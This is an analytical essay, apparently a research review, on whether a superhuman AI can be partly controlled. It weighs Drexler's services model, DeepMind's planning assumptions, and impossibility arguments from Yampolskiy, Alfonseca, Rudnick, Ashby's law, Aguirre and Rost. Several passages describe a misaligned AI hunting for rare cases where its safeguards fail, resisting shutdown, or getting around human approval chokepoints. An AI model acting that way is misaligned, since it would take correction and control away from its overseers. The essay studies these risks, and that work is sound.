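You expect Deep Blue to beat you because of what you know about its aim and skill, which goes beyond your predictions of its individual moves. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Deep Blue makes the same move, you should worry, because it has probably found something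 you missed.

The prediction depends on knowing the program's goal. People may not know a superhuman AI's goal, but according to Arbital they could still recognise some of its methods. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it was built to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

The word "superintelligent" does not imply that the AI will succeed at everything, even in games. No amount of intelligence would let it beat someone who knows how to play tic-tac-toe. Drexler finds a similar mistaken inference in discussions of strategy. Bostrom wrote of "superpowers", such as exceptional skill at hacking, and defined them by comparison with everyone else, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. An AI might be far better at hacking than anyone alive today and still lack that superpower if the defenders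 had equally good AI.

Missing information also limits what intelligence can do. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that these limits are looser than people think. Someone who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the centre square is a good first move without having played a game. Similarly, according to the essay, people can work out what a superhuman AI will be like before one exists, and the AI could work out how to build new technologies without lengthy experiments. One commenter replied that no AI could play expertly on a pinball table it knew only from a photograph, because the photograph doesn't show every bump and worn part. The AI might need far fewer practice balls than a person, the commenter said, but it would need some. The essayist answered that the AI could get the information in other ways, and that AlphaFold, an AI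 that predicts the shapes of proteins, had found far more in existing data than people had.

The more an AI needs to experiment, the easier it may be to control, since people might notice the experiments and stop them. But researchers who say that an AI can't understand an unfamiliar pinball table by thought alone should be careful about claiming to understand an unbuilt AI that way.

### One agent or many services

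Most descriptions of superhuman AI feature a single agent that has goals, makes plans and keeps improving itself. Drexler, who wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks this picture is modelled too closely on human beings. Nearly everyone in the field warns against imagining an AI with human emotions, but even the emotionless rational agent of economic theory began as an idealised human decision-maker.

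AI developers routinely separate learning from competence. They can train a system, test it, and release a fixed version that learns nothing from its users. People who treat an AI as a very clever human confuse the two, because we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, and in people these abilities usually come together. They then naturally expect a superhuman AI to keep changing as it works.

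Drexler's alternative is a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a limited task and stops. Together they could do everything a superhuman agent could, including developing new services. Translation is his example of a service that could be superhuman without being dangerous. A perfect translator would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. It would have no reason to seek money or resist being switched off, since neither would improve the translation.

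In the earlier example, a laboratory's AI designs its successor's training. If that AI is a single agent, the reviewers mainly have to worry about its goals. In Drexler's version, one service would propose a plan, another would look for faults in it, and a third would predict what people might object to. This gives the reviewers more to control, such as what information each service receives, what it remembers between tasks, and which other services it can exchange messages with. They can also ask two competing services the same question and compare the answers.

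The failures to guard against would differ too. A group of services might unintentionally start to behave like an agent. People could also assemble an agent deliberately, and Drexler expects that somebody will unless others prevent it. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Shah and colleagues warn that if a dangerous ability arises only when several components work together, a safeguard built into one of them may achieve little, because a criminal could rebuild that component without it.

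AI has not developed quite as Drexler expected. He thought that services such as translation and aircraft design would probably run on substantially different systems. By early 2025, as Shah and colleagues describe, the trend was towards general-purpose models that can translate, write code and do mathematics. A company can still run copies of one model as separate services with separate memories. But Drexler's method of having services check each other relies on differences between them, and copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors.

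### The hardest case or the likeliest

The engineer with the unfinished press could design her floor for the heaviest press anyone might ever build, or for the one the maker will probably deliver. Similarly, people who describe a superhuman AI could describe the most capable system anyone might ever build, or the one developers will probably build.

Yampolskiy analyses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself to become more intelligent. He reasons, as computer scientists do about difficult problems, that if people can control this system, they can control weaker ones. He also expects technical progress to force people to face this case eventually, and he thinks they will then get only one chance, though they may get several with weaker systems. He admits that there may be worse cases, such as a superintelligence designed to be malevolent.

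In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues prepare for a nearer case, AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is slightly below superhuman AI. They think their methods could also work on moderately stronger systems, but they leave superintelligence to later research. Their reason is that researchers who prepare too early may spend years on safeguards that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, and that safeguards are much easier to design when you know how the dangerous ability will arise.

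Worst-case analysis can be far too pessimistic. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best way to divide up limited resources, takes exponentially long on its worst inputs but runs fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the bad inputs are extremely rare, so that a slight random change usually turns one into an easy input. Their result is less reassuring for AI control, because a misaligned AI would have reason to search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, whereas nobody is trying to feed the simplex algorithm its worst inputs.

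Which case to study depends on the conclusion someone wants to reach. Anyone who promises that a method is safe against any AI has to cover the hardest case, but anyone who wants to prove control impossible should start from the easiest, because if that AI can't be controlled, harder ones can't be either. Yampolskiy argues that control is impossible but starts from the hardest case. Even if he is right about it, people might still be able to control weaker AI, and he leaves those cases to future work.

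Anyone who plans for the likely case has to assume a limit on what the AI can do. Shimi accepts finding a method that works without a limit, or solving the problem within a limit that is either realistic or enforced. The engineer could enforce one by hiring a crane that can't lift more than 40 tonnes. Shimi objects to people who pick a limit because it makes the problem solvable, which he calls "not an argument, just a wish". Shah and colleagues try to find a realistic limit, and they state the assumptions behind it.

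### Five assumptions on paper

Assumptions do the most harm when nobody notices them. Shimi lists several that scientists make out of habit. One is that they can study a system without its surroundings, yet attackers have extracted secrets from computers by measuring how much power the processor uses, a detail that security models usually leave out. Another is that a system will respond simply to an intervention, but when a drug blocks one signalling pathway in cancer cells, they may switch to another. Scientists may also assume that the future will resemble the average of what they see now, which would fail if a powerful AI steered the world towards outcomes that are currently very unlikely. Shimi asks scientists to notice these assumptions and argue for them, not to give them up.

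Shah and colleagues did this for five of their own assumptions. They explicitly state what would falsify only the first assumption, but the falsifying conditions for the other four follow from how they define and use those assumptions.

| Assumption | Main evidence | What would falsify it | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Its long record of progress, and the lack of a strong rival | Progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, or another approach takes over | After a stall, little that matters for safety. After a takeover, many of the safety plans |
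| There is no human ceiling | AI already beats people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures | AI stops improving in field after field once it matches the best people | The plan relies on AI to help with oversight more than it needs to |
| Timelines are uncertain, and very capable AI by 2030 is plausible | Forecasts disagree widely, and past ones were poor | Strong evidence that such AI is decades away | Quick methods have displaced slower research that might give firmer guarantees |
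| AI research may accelerate itself | Some economic models, and surveys of AI researchers | Evidence that new ideas get harder to find too fast for AI to keep up | Preparations for very short warning times are wasted |
| Progress is approximately continuous | Large jumps are rare in technology, and broad test scores rise fairly smoothly | A large jump across many abilities without a matching rise in what developers put in | Tests on one generation of AI no longer give warning about the next |

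The evidence for acceleration includes a simple model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β) I^λ,

where λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and θ sets the overall speed. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, the effort is I = cA, and the equation becomes

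dA/dt = θc^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Progress becomes runaway if λ/β is greater than 1. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. If λ is 1, a ratio of 0.83 means that each doubling of A takes about 15% longer than the one before, while a ratio of 1.2 would make each doubling about 11% quicker. The chess estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, and the estimates for other kinds of software are typically above 1 but no more conclusive. The assumption is only that runaway progress is plausible, and these estimates are enough to support that. The model also leaves out the experiments that researchers need to run, which would slow progress, and the extra computers they would probably buy, which would speed it up.

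If AI never surpasses human ability, arrives slowly, or doesn't accelerate, DeepMind will have prepared for something that didn't happen. The other two assumptions are more dangerous to get wrong, because people would be relying on safeguards that no longer suit the AI.

### Whether the current paradigm continues

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as one in which developers use ever more computing power and data, turn these resources into abilities through learning and search, and invent algorithms that use these resources more efficiently. They assume this will remain the main way of improving AI for the foreseeable future, and they examine the evidence as far as 2030.

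Much of that evidence concerns whether the growth can last. The computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, faster than mobile phone use spread in the 1980s. Shah and colleagues rely on a study by Sevilla and others, who checked whether shortages of electricity, chips or data, or the time signals take to pass through a network, would prevent a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. They concluded that probably none of these would. Better algorithms had also been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

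Rival approaches also start with fewer trained people and less suitable equipment. Shah and colleagues mention the opposing argument that the rising cost of the current approach gives investors more reason to look for a cheaper one.

The assumption can fail in two ways. If progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, much of DeepMind's research loses its relevance, but the danger doesn't arise either. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, the danger remains but many of the plans no longer apply, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

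By December 2026, neither had happened. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is hard to reconcile with a stall, and the leading models still depend on large-scale training. But 20 months is a short test of an assumption about the years to 2030. The definition is also broad enough to still apply after a good deal of change, since it includes the tools people attach to models and the agents they build from them.

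A change within the current paradigm could therefore upset DeepMind's plan, even if the plan is right to assume that the paradigm will continue. Shah and colleagues left out the risk that an AI's goals drift while it is in use, partly because current models learned so little after training. In 2026, Patel still considered the inability to learn on the job a basic weakness of models. If a company fixes that weakness using the current paradigm's methods of learning and search, DeepMind will face a risk that its plan leaves out.

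### Whether progress is continuous

Approximate continuity means that AI's general abilities rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues can tolerate jumps that are rare enough to deal with, are each confined to a narrow ability, and don't take a model from incapable to reliable at a task in one step.

Up to early 2025, AI models mostly improved predictably as computing power increased. When researchers used smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times the computing power, their predictions for broad tests were wrong by at most 20 percentage points. Individual tasks were less predictable. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90% correct and found only a few. One was GPT-3's performance on a set of mathematical word problems, which jumped after a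 more than tenfold increase in computing power.

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. At 80% a step, the whole answer is right about 11% of the time. At 90% it is right 35% of the time, and at 99% it is right 90% of the time. The model has improved gradually, but a graph of fully correct answers shows a jump. Shah and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, because many real-world tasks, such as writing a working program, require the whole answer to be right.

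Testing each generation of AI mainly helps developers find mistaken assumptions while the system is still weak enough for mistakes to be survivable. If continuity fails, developers lose that benefit and would have to prepare for almost any ability at any time, which Shah and colleagues consider impractical.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on the assumption but didn't clearly refute it. October's burst of mathematical results was an enormous jump in a short time, but only in one field, and DeepMind's assumption concerns general abilities. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic doesn't refute the assumption either, because most of the speed-up came from AI's own share of the research, and research effort counts as an input whether it comes from people or machines. A proper test of continuity would measure how much work the AI was doing and compare it with how much the next model improved.

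This makes the assumption less reassuring than its name suggests. Shah and colleagues did not assume progress would be smooth over time. They thought AI might speed up safety research too, and that aligned systems could eventually help align their successors. But if safety work doesn't keep pace, progress could be continuous in their sense and still leave a laboratory a week, instead of a year, to test one generation of AI before the next arrives.

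## Checking whether control has been proved impossible

If somebody has proved that even partial control of a superhuman AI is impossible, researchers should stop assuming that people can partly control one. The engineer can usefully assume that her press weighs 40 tonnes, but not that it has a negative weight, because no press could match her calculations.

Several writers offer a proof that control is impossible, or something close to one, but they don't all mean the same thing by control. An argument might rule out full control, in which the AI follows every instruction whatever happens, or guaranteed control, in which people can be certain of some stated result. Only an argument against partial control would refute the premise. In the form with five blanks, a proof against guaranteed control would rule out entering 100% for the reliability, but people could still enter 99%.

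Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control is unattainable, defining it as full predictability of the AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. People don't have that kind of control even over a dog, though they can partly control one. Haider may well be right, but that wouldn't contradict the premise that a superhuman AI can be partly controlled.

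### An order that nobody can obey

Yampolskiy's shortest argument that no AI can be under full explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" An AI under such control would carry out every order to the letter. But if it obeys this one, it must disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done as it was told, so nothing it does counts as carrying out the order.

The argument works if control means obeying every possible order and "Disobey!" counts as an order. It doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence. A human recruit can't obey that order either, yet sergeants can still control their platoons. Yampolskiy's own example of complete control, the tic-tac-toe program, avoids the paradox because it has no command that means "disobey". A laboratory could also list the orders its AI has to follow. In the formula for control, the set G contains outcomes that people might choose, and "Disobey!" doesn't describe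 an outcome.

Yampolskiy thinks partial control would probably be insufficient in most cases, though he concedes that people might trade some control for some safety and accept a limited risk. He raises a more serious challenge when he says that partial safety doesn't exist where extinction is at stake. If safeguards left a 1% chance of extinction every year, the chance of surviving a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so even a small annual risk makes extinction likely if it never falls.

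Now suppose that the risk starts at 1% and halves each year because people keep improving the safeguards. The total risk over all future years is then less than 2%. Partial safety can therefore be very valuable if it lasts long enough for people to build something better, and Yampolskiy's remark is right only about safeguards that never improve.

### The halting problem

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. Suppose such a predictor existed. Somebody could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever" and running for ever if the prediction is "stops". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the predictor can't exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program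 can answer it correctly for every input.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues posted in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021, extends Turing's result to AI. They treat a superintelligence as a program R that receives the state of the world as its input D. It is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. The strategy needs a checker, Harm(R, D), which gives the answer "true" if the program would do harm and "false" if it would not. The proof that no such checker exists has four steps:

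1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something that harms people.
2. HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only if T stops, so it harms people exactly when T stops.
3. Anyone with a checker that was right about every program could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T stops.
4. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T and I, so no checker is right about every program.

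Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and that the world might present it with any input. They conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

The proof is correct, but its assumption also holds for an ordinary laptop, which can run any program if we ignore the limits of its memory. Nobody can write a checker that is right about every program the laptop's owner might install. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee of safety. So the theorem applies equally to a superhuman AI and to machines that people already partly control.

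The usual reply is that many particular programs can be decided even though the general problem is undecidable, and Yampolskiy also notes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. For example, a program that prints the number 7 and stops is provably harmless. A cautious checker could let a program run only after finding a proof that it is harmless. If its definition of harm is right, it never lets a harmful program through. It also blocks many harmless programs, so it fails Alfonseca's definition of containment, which requires letting harmless programs act. Someone who wants only partial control can accept that limitation.

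A time limit also helps, because it makes the question decidable. If a timer cuts the power after a million steps, HaltHarm can do harm only if T stops within a million steps. A checker can find that out by running T for a million steps in isolation.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Engineers use formal verification to prove programs correct, but only narrow kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need powerful sensors and the whole world as its input, so they think it couldn't be formally verified. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which AI would be useful, and the theorem doesn't support it. Even if they are right, engineers might still be able to verify something smaller, such as the timer.

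The paper uses a puzzle about busy beavers to show how hard the checking would be. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it stops. When the paper was written, mathematicians knew the record for certain only for programs with up to four internal states. For five states they had a champion that ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs that nobody could prove would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of those with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the champion. The collaborators sorted the programs into types and worked through the hardest ones individually. The general problem is still undecidable, and a five-state program is tiny compared with any AI, so their success doesn't make an AI easy to check.

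### Whether a lesser mind can limit a greater one

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, makes the boldest claim, that no possible world contains humans who control a superintelligence. This is stronger than saying that the laws of physics prevent it. A perpetual motion machine breaks the laws of our world, but a married bachelor couldn't exist under any laws. Rudnick's argument has ten steps and depends on three premises:

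- A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
- To solve the control problem is to be able to limit what a superintelligence can do.
- Whoever limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.

If humans solved the problem, at least one of them would have to be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the first premise.

The third premise already contains most of the conclusion, and Rudnick concedes that the premise is false for minds in general. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant climb a tree and bite down on a leaf. The fungus is less intelligent than the ant, and it seems to work on the ant's muscles without entering its brain. Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences, which excludes the ant. Rudnick suggests there may be a threshold of intelligence above which only an equal can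 impose limits, but admits that the true reason is unknown. Without a reason, the premise just restates the conclusion that humans can't limit a superintelligence.

Rudnick supports this claim with a comparison to chess. Nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game, and Rudnick treats control as a larger game whose only rules are the laws of physics, so that intelligence alone decides the result. But the result also depends on the starting position. If AlphaZero starts with only a king, it can't checkmate a beginner, however well it plays. People who build an AI can partly choose what it starts with, though they have to leave it something if they want it to do useful work.

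Rudnick partly accepts two further objections. The first is that people might give an AI a goal while it is still weak, and it might keep that goal as it improves itself. The second is that a superintelligence might agree to a limit. In both cases something less intelligent has limited a superintelligence, so the third premise is false as it stands. Rudnick repairs it by requiring a *significant* limit, one that exists only because people intervened and that lasts as long as the AI does. An early goal doesn't qualify, because damage might change it, for example if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the AI's memory.

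But a limit that might fail won't necessarily fail. In some possible worlds no cosmic ray hits the wrong bit and the AI keeps its goal to the end, and one such world is enough to refute the claim that the limit must fail. Rudnick has shown at most that people can't be sure in advance that a limit will last forever. This is an argument against guaranteed and permanent control, but it doesn't refute a laboratory's claim to control a training run for 90 days.

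### Eight disturbances and two responses

Chin and colleagues take the requirement of requisite variety, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, from a law by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In a simple case, the law shows exactly how much a weak controller can do.

Imagine a dial with eight settings, from 0 to 7. One of eight disturbances moves it to one of them. The regulator sees the new setting and can either leave the dial alone or turn it back by one. Its best strategy is to leave the dial alone on even numbers and turn it back on odd ones, so that it always ends at 0, 2, 4 or 6.

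No strategy can reduce the number of final settings below four. If the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the dial ends at two different settings. Each final setting can therefore come from at most two disturbances, one for each response, so eight disturbances lead to at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 settings.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article from the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, gives the general rule. If V is the variety of something in bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, then

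V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where E stands for the outcomes, D for the disturbances and R for the responses. K is buffering, the variety that something passive absorbs, as thick walls do for a heated room. For the dial, V(D) is 3, V(R) is 1 and K is 0, so at least 2 bits of variety remain, which is four outcomes.

Full control means holding the dial at a single setting, which takes eight responses. The law therefore rules out full control by the weaker party, but the regulator with two responses still has partial control, because it halves the number of outcomes. Whether that is enough depends on which outcomes are dangerous. If only 7 is a disaster, two responses prevent it every time. If 4, 5, 6 and 7 are all disasters, turning the dial back prevents only the 4. If the disturbances are equally likely, the dial then ends at a safe setting in five cases out of eight. An adversary who could choose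 the disturbance would pick 5, 6 or 7 and cause a disaster every time.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute applied the law to AI in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In his rough version, a control system needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors, under bylaws that require everyone to do what the fern wants. He concludes that it "approaches a mathematical fact" that no person will ever control a superintelligence.

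That version of the law is too strong. A thermostat can only switch a heater on or off, yet it controls the temperature of a room with more than 10²⁶ molecules of air. The molecules' movements mostly cancel out, and the law counts only disturbances that would change the outcome people care about. The Principia Cybernetica article gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements. It still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment, because blind movement is usually enough to bring it somewhere better. The fern is also a poor comparison because it has no goals and played no part in setting up General Motors.

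Still, an AI's actions won't cancel out, as the movements of molecules do, if it directs them all at one result. People then have to change the terms in the inequality. They can remove disturbances, for example by cutting the AI's connection to the internet, or add buffering, such as a mandatory delay before any of its plans takes effect. They can also get more responses by using other AIs as assistants, but then they have to control those AIs too.

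Aguirre says "approaches" because the formal results about AI are less thorough and less well checked than those in pure mathematics, and because he hopes someone might build a general intelligence by quite different methods and prove it safe. He also argues, without using Ashby's law, that people can't control what they can't understand or predict, and that anyone who could predict a superintelligence would be superintelligent too. Deep Blue's programmers are a counterexample to the second claim, though they had the advantage of knowing its goal.

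### The slow chief executive

Aguirre (2025) makes a fuller case in *Control Inversion*. He defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand the AI, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that this level of control over a superintelligence is "essentially unattainable".

Aguirre argues that control is adversarial, so people would be in conflict with something faster and more capable than they are, and would lose whatever constraints they had initially placed on it. He also argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from people in speed, complexity and depth of thought that their control of it would be impossible or meaningless. Finally, he argues that companies in a race, under economic pressure to delegate, will undermine their own controls.

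His main illustration is a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten ordinary working weeks. The staff aren't hostile, but they can't wait for her, so they develop well-meaning ways to work around her and gradually move her authority to themselves. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, describes this outcome in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*, and finds the illustration quite persuasive.

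The effect of a speed difference depends on whether errors grow or shrink between the controller's interventions. In the linear system described earlier, the uncontrolled part grew by 10% a step. At that rate, if the executive can intervene only once every 50 steps, a small error becomes 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as large before she can correct it. If the error instead shrinks by 10% a step, it falls to 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 of its original size, leaving her little to correct. A slow controller can therefore manage a fast system whose errors shrink without intervention. Aguirre's executive loses control because her company's departures from her wishes build up while she sleeps.

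She could also make some decisions wait for her. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports simulations in which agents needed authorisation to pass institutional chokepoints. The delays reduced the advantage of the more intelligent agents most. Suppose one agent needs 100 days for a task, another needs one day, and both must get ten approvals that take a day each. If they can work while they wait, the slow agent still finishes in 100 days but the fast one now takes ten, so its advantage falls from a factor of 100 to ten. The paper also argues that a new superintelligence would begin with roughly the knowledge of its time and could add to it only as fast as physical experiments allow.

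The simulated agents could not avoid the delays, but the company in Aguirre's story finds a way to. According to the paper, even an AI that can manipulate people would have to get past institutional and technical chokepoints before it had decisive control. That may be true of a bank that requires two signatures and a physical key, but it is less convincing where a tired manager only has to click "approve". We can't learn from the simulation which kind of chokepoint a laboratory will have.

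The abstract of *Control Inversion* also says that a technical route to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory, through formally verified systems that developers build with extreme care and make more capable step by step. Aguirre thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities. So he doesn't claim to have proved control impossible, and his argument about racing companies concerns what people will probably do. His conclusion also applies to all five properties together. A laboratory that lost the first four but could still shut its AI down would have partial control, although if the adversarial argument is right, the laboratory could lose that ability too.

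How far the first argument holds depends on whether the AI becomes an adversary, which Carlsmith's inequality leaves open even for a very capable AI. The second argument is harder to answer because it applies even if the AI never becomes an adversary, just as the executive's loyal staff take over her company by being useful.

### Governing across a gap in ability

Political institutions already put less expert people in charge of more expert ones. A legislature can't set interest rates as well as its central bank, but it can follow the bank's explanations, judge its record and take its powers away. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that such arrangements all depend on an assumption nobody had needed to state, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal thinking ability. Rost calls this cognitive comparability.

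Rost tests the assumption against six requirements for institutions, drawn from political theory and AI safety research. They are legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, non-domination, subsidiarity (keeping decisions at the lowest level that can handle them) and resilience. An arrangement that fails any one of them is inadequate. Rost applies them first to existing bodies, where the difference in ability is real but limited, and then to an imagined superintelligence with authority over a restricted area.

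The superintelligence fails four of the six. Two of the failures look fixable by better design, which could keep its authority within bounds and make the arrangement resilient. Rost thinks the other two need new theory. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if citizens can follow the reasons for it, and they couldn't follow the reasons for the superintelligence's power. Philip Pettit, another philosopher, defines freedom as the absence of anyone with an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in your life. By that standard, even a perfectly kind superintelligence dominates people who can't effectively contest its decisions.

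In Rost's case, an AI governs people, whereas the working premise is that people control an AI, so the four failures don't directly apply. Corrigibility, which matters most for the premise, isn't one of the four. Rost treats it as an open research question whether a system that can resist correction can be made to accept it.

Another of Rost's findings applies more directly to partial control. Institutions use several checks so that one can catch what another misses, but when an AI is far more capable than people, the checks weaken together because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight. Suppose three inspectors each miss one dangerous plan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same plan one time in a thousand. If they miss plans because none of them can understand the AI's reasoning, they may all miss as many as one in ten. A laboratory that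 multiplies the error rates of its safeguards could therefore underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous plan by a factor of a hundred.

### What the lack of a solution shows

Nobody has proved partial control impossible, but nobody has shown how to control a superhuman AI either. Some people take the lack of a method as evidence that it can't be done. A list of failed approaches can't establish that, given Yudkowsky's point about approaches nobody has thought of yet. Paul Christiano replies, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, that cleanly stated problems about algorithms tend to be solved within about ten years or proved impossible, and that early failures are weak evidence of how hard a problem is unless they lead to an impossibility proof. He adds that such a proof would be useful because it would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build the dangerous systems.

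Researchers' failure to solve the control problem so far does little to show that it can't be solved. Suppose you gave the problem a 50% chance of being solvable, and researchers a 30% chance of solving it by now if it was. Their failure should lower your estimate to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.5), or about 41%. It would fall much further if you had expected them to succeed by now. But more than ten years have passed since Bostrom's book without a solution or a proof that it's impossible. By Christiano's rule, this suggests that control isn't a clean problem, and a messy one may need a great deal of work even if every part of it is solvable.

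Many of the most pessimistic people don't base their view on control being impossible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, one of which expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. That camp's core thesis is that people are not on track to develop methods of control before they build superintelligence. Someone can hold this view and still work from the premise that partial control is possible.

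### What survives

The arguments differ in how much they should worry someone who assumes only partial control.

| Argument | What it rules out | Force against partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's "Disobey!" | Obedience to every possible order | None |
| Alfonseca's halting-problem proof | A checker that is right about every program | Slight, since a cautious checker can block what it can't judge |
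| Rudnick's "no possible world" | At most, certainty that a limit will last as long as the AI | Slight |
| Ashby's law | Full control with too few responses | Strong as a limit on its extent, but it doesn't forbid it |
| Aguirre's slow executive | All five properties of meaningful control, on the current path | Strong if errors grow between checks or the AI can avoid the chokepoints |
| Rost's comparability argument | Legitimate rule by a superintelligence, under existing theory | Moderate, because separate checks may fail together |

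The arguments from paradox and from definition claim the most certainty, but they weaken the case for partial control less than the others do. The more serious arguments depend on facts about a particular AI and the people around it, so they can't show in advance that partial control is impossible, though they can make a particular claim of control much harder to defend. In the example of the AI that designs its successor's training, ten reviewers were to keep control for 90 days. If the AI works 50 times as fast as they do, it has the equivalent of more than 12 years to find a change that none of them would understand.

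## Deciding what the assumption can justify

Nobody has proved that partial control is possible or that it is impossible, so researchers can assume either without contradicting a theorem. Similarly, nothing the engineer knows about her press rules out 40 tonnes or 55, so she needs a reason for the figure she writes down and a way to decide which parts of the factory should be allowed to depend on it.

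### Hope, and having no alternative

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that people who investigate a question have to hope it has an answer they can reach, because otherwise investigating would be pointless. He compared them to a general who must capture a position or see his country ruined. The general has to plan as if the position can be captured, since no other assumption leads to a plan, but he can do this in hope, without having to believe it.

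Peirce's hope is a reason to investigate whether people can partly control a superhuman AI, but not to expect that they can, because "no" would also answer the question. The general has no alternative to attacking, whereas a company that has not built a superhuman AI can still decide not to. Its position resembles the general's only if somebody else is about to build one anyway.

Hans Reichenbach used a similar argument in 1938 to defend induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Suppose a factory tests 100 lamps and finds 12 faulty. Induction means estimating the long-run share of faulty lamps at 12% and correcting the estimate as more results come in. Reichenbach could not prove that there is a long-run share. But if there is one, the observed share must eventually get as close to it as anyone likes and stay that close, because that is what "long-run share" means.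 If there isn't one, no other method could find it. He compared this to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save the patient, but knows that if anything will, the operation will.

This argument applies poorly to control research. Reichenbach had a particular method that works if any method does. Nobody knows of a safeguard that would control a superhuman AI if anything could, so for control research the argument shows only that people who don't look for a method won't find one. Even for lamps, the argument supports many different rules. For example, a rule that adds 1,000/n percentage points to the observed share after n lamps reaches the same long-run figure, but after 100 lamps it gives 22% instead of 12%.

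We also lose almost nothing by relying on induction if the world turns out to have no regularities. Control research, however, takes money and skilled people away from other work, and it may encourage companies to build superhuman AI. Unlike people who get only one try at controlling an AI, the lamp tester can fail as many times as necessary.

### Accepting a claim without believing it

In 1992 two philosophers separately described how someone can reasonably rely on a claim they don't believe. L. Jonathan Cohen defined believing something as being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it as adopting a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, even if she doesn't believe it. Acceptance, unlike belief, is voluntary, so she can stop accepting the claim when the trial ends.

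Cohen added that people who accept a claim are committed to what follows from it. If a laboratory accepts that it can control its AI and that a controlled AI would cure diseases, it has to accept that its AI will cure diseases. That conclusion has no better support than the assumption that the AI can be controlled, which is easy to forget once the two are in separate documents. Similarly, the engineer's colleagues might copy her beam sizes without the line "assume 40 tonnes" at the top of the sheet.

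Michael Bratman gives the example of a chair and a tall ladder that you think are both very likely, and equally likely, to be sound. You sit on the chair without a thought, but you check the ladder before you climb it, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse. What you can sensibly take for granted therefore depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, as well as on how confident you are. Similarly, a 70% chance that control is attainable may be plenty for choosing a thesis topic but far too little for switching on a superhuman AI.

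The computer scientist Conitzer is unusually open about accepting the assumption in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He asks whether aligning an AI that is as far above people as people are above ants would even be a good outcome. He therefore assumes that such alignment is technically possible, calls this "a big assumption", and leaves feasibility to others.

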